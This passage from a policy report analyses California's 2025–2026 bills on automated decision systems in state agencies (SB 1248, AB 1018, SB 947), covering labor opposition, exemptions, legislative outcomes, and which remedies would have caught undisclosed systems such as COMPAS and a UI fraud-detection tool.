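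The bill had several exceptions. An agency could still use software to check whether an application met minimum requirements the agency had set in advance. A refusal could be based on an output alone if a federal or state law expressly allowed it. The bill also left out "competitive determinations", which presumably meant decisions such as choosing among grant applicants.

Cabaldon wanted agencies to use more automation. He wrote that applications for food assistance and Medi-Cal can take weeks or months, and that nurses and teachers wait too long for licenses. He cited evidence that automation had raised successful Medicaid renewals by 21.6 percentage points and cut refusals over paperwork by 8.3 points. He argued that if software approved the simple applications, caseworkers would have more time for difficult ones. Elevate California, the only registered supporter, made the same argument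 about licensing boards.

The Medicaid figures are encouraging, but they are about renewing coverage. They are not evidence that software can predict fraud or crime well, or that a human reviewer will notice its errors.

The unions AFSCME California and SEIU California opposed the bill, as did the California Federation of Labor Unions. They feared that automation would erode workers' professional judgment, change or eliminate their jobs, and make them accountable for systems they could not audit. They also objected that nobody had consulted them. AFSCME made the same complaint about SB 430, Cabaldon's earlier bill on local agencies.

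Beth Malinowski of SEIU California told senators that the bill could interfere with contract talks between the state and its largest union, which were about to begin. Cabaldon said he had no intention of interfering, but he warned that agencies would keep automating anyway, Melhado reported.

The unions' best objection was that the bill did not define human review. They wanted public employees to be "in command" of these systems, not merely "in the loop". Parole agents who choose a sanction first and then adjust the form to match are technically in the loop, and so are exam reviewers who watch only the moments Proctorio highlights. A rule that only required human review would allow both practices.

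The unions also argued that approvals can matter as much as refusals, yet the bill required human review only before an adverse action. Their argument is convincing for nursing licenses, where a wrong approval could put patients at risk, but less so for food assistance, where reviewing every approval would bring back much of the delay that Cabaldon wanted to reduce.

Staff of the privacy committee also asked whether an agency had to tell people about a system or could just make an internal note, and whether its own employees could carry out the bias checks. They noted that the bill had no enforcement scheme and put no agency in charge of oversight.

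The bill passed its two policy committees 13 to 0 and 9 to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file on May 4 and held it there on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026). Legislators often stop bills this way without a public explanation. The committee may have held the bill because of its expected cost, the unions' opposition or both.

The bill would have had little effect on the six disclosed systems even if it had passed. It used a definition of "state agency" that normally excludes California State University, so it would not have applied to Proctorio, Turnitin or the university's automatic admissions, although Cabaldon used the admissions as an example of automation already under way.

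### AB 1018: notice and a right to appeal

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 would instead give rights to the people a system affects. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, its two sponsors were SEIU California and TechEquity Action. SEIU California opposed SB 1248 but was evidently not against regulating automated decisions in principle.

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. That September, Bauer-Kahan postponed it to the following year to have more time to talk with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to LAist. It returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form.

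The bill's August 28 text would have required businesses and state or local agencies to notify people when using a covered system in an important decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the organization would have had 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person could then ask which of their characteristics the system had assessed, where the data came from and whether a human had reviewed the output. Organizations with more than 25 employees would also have had to let people correct wrong data and appeal the decision.

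These rights would have filled a gap. California already requires state agencies to label messages about services and benefits when generative AI produces them, and to explain how to contact a human employee. So the state must tell a claimant when AI wrote their letter, but AB 302 doesn't require it to tell them when software scored their claim for fraud.

The final bill would not have filled that gap, however. A late amendment exempted any system whose sole purpose is to detect or respond to fraud or identity theft. The exemption probably covered the employment department's fraud scoring, although the mass stoppage of benefits in 2020 was the best California example of why people need notice and an appeal.

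Earlier versions of the bill had required impact assessments and outside audits. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) explains that the August amendments removed both. OCBC, a business group in Orange County, welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill because it would add compliance costs and expose companies to lawsuits. The bill's definition also gained an exclusion for spreadsheets, which should have resolved the State Water Board's complaint about Excel workbooks.

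The August 28 amendments also weakened enforcement. Local prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner could no longer sue, leaving only the Attorney General. Courts could still impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but until 2030 the Attorney General would usually have had to give an offender 60 days to fix the problem first. The Attorney General also normally represents state agencies in court, so lawsuits against them seem unlikely.

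The two bills would have covered different systems from the second inventory:

| System | SB 1248 | AB 1018, final text |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Possibly, if a prison class is a "service" | Possibly, for placement in vocational training |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Possibly, for access to reentry programs | Probably not |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Probably not | Probably not |
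| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Yes | Probably not, because of the fraud exemption |
| Proctorio | No | Probably, in discipline cases |
| Turnitin's AI writing detection tool | No | Unclear, because it scores an essay and not a student |

Neither bill covers criminal justice, so both leave out the parole system, although Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 had included parole decisions. Most of AB 1018 would not have applied to the Medi-Cal risk model either, because the final text exempted organizations covered by the federal medical privacy law from nearly every requirement except the initial notice.

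AB 1018 apparently died when the session ended. Its last recorded action was on August 30, when the Senate made it ready for a final vote, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. California generally requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so after the August 28 amendments, the Senate could vote only on August 31, the last day of the session, and the Assembly would have had to approve the Senate's changes that same day. There is no record of either vote.

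### The laws signed in September 2026

No law that Newsom signed that month appears to change what agencies must report under AB 302 or limit how they score prisoners, claimants or students.

The closest is SB 947, which regulates automated decisions about workers. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). An employer that relies *primarily* on a system must have a person corroborate the output, notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, the last day he could, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

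Legislative staff estimated state agencies' costs for SB 7, a very similar bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, so SB 947 probably also covers the state as an employer. If so, it will protect state employees against automated firing. SB 1248 would have given a weaker form of that protection to people refused benefits. But SB 947's rule is about discipline and dismissal, so it would not have applied to California State University's trial of software for screening job applicants.

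The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and opposed SB 1248, although both would have banned relying solely on a system's output. The difference makes sense for a labor group, since SB 947 protects workers from their employers' software, whereas SB 1248 would have regulated software that might do some of those workers' jobs. SB 947 was also one of eight AI bills that unions had pressed Newsom to sign. He signed only some of them, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

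Another new law requires public colleges and universities, including California State University, to create AI training for students, faculty and staff that also covers procurement, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The training could help with the inventory if it teaches staff who choose software to recognize a high-risk system, but the announcement does not mention the inventory.

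Newsom also signed two bills on AI audits. One creates a registry of auditors, and the other directs the state's Government Operations Agency to approve independent organizations that assess the risks of large AI models. According to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), the system of outside reviews is voluntary. The laws may make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but they do not require anyone to audit the prisons' risk scores or the employment department's fraud tool.

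### Which remedy would have prevented which failure

Audits would have been the most effective way to fix the missing entries. An auditor who compared the 2024 answers with public documents would have found COMPAS in the prison regulations and the Thomson Reuters tool in the employment department's reports to the Legislature. The same comparison would have found the Medi-Cal risk model before the second inventory.

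The choice of agencies would matter a great deal. If three of the 165 agencies that declared nothing in the second survey were using a high-risk system, an auditor who checked ten of the 165 at random would have about an 83 percent chance of missing all three. Starting with the large agencies would work much better. The California State Auditor has already examined several of the listed systems or the programs that use them, so the state has people who could do these checks.

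An auditor would still need the power to settle disagreements about what counts as a high-risk system, because the corrections department knew about its risk tools but thought the law did not cover them.

Penalties would have given the corrections department a reason to ask whether its narrow reading was correct. But a fine is a clumsy penalty, because it only moves public money from one part of the government to another. The federal rule makes agencies stop using a system that lacks the required safeguards, which puts more pressure on the people who depend on that system. California could apply the same idea to undeclared systems, with a grace period like the one in AB 1018 so that a paperwork mistake doesn't suddenly shut down fraud checks.

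Penalties might lead agencies to declare too many systems, but that is a less serious error than declaring too few. Agencies withdrew seven entries in 2026, and sorting those out took only some meetings and written explanations. A penalty for missing the deadline might also have helped with the late second report, which no other remedy discussed here would have fixed.

By checking contracts, the Department of Technology would have found up to four of the six systems in use, since companies sell COMPAS, UI Fraud Detect, Proctorio and Turnitin. It might have missed Turnitin's detector during its free trial, and it would not have found the static risk assessment, because no company owns it. The department would also have had to ask agencies whether they were using each product.

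In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have stopped agencies from buying automated decision systems until the Department of Technology adopted a purchasing standard. He said parts of the bill would delay projects and raise costs. That objection does not apply to searching contracts the state has already signed.

**Limits on use** are meant to prevent harm and would not have added entries to either inventory. SB 1248 could have affected the employment department's mass stoppage of benefits in December 2020. If stopping a payment counted as an adverse action, staff would have had to review all 1.1 million flagged claims before stopping payments. At five minutes per claim, that would have taken about 92,000 hours, or roughly 50 people working for a year. The department would have had to flag far fewer claims, leave some payments running while it investigated, or approve the flags without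 properly checking them. The first two options would have spared many honest claimants, but the bill had no standard for human review that would have ruled out the third.

SB 1248 and AB 1018 both kept AB 302's basic definition of an automated decision system, so an agency that decided its tool didn't meet that definition could have ignored the bills' limits as easily as it ignored the inventory survey. Nobody outside the agency had clear authority to overrule that decision under SB 1248, while AB 1018 would have let a court do so only if the Attorney General sued.
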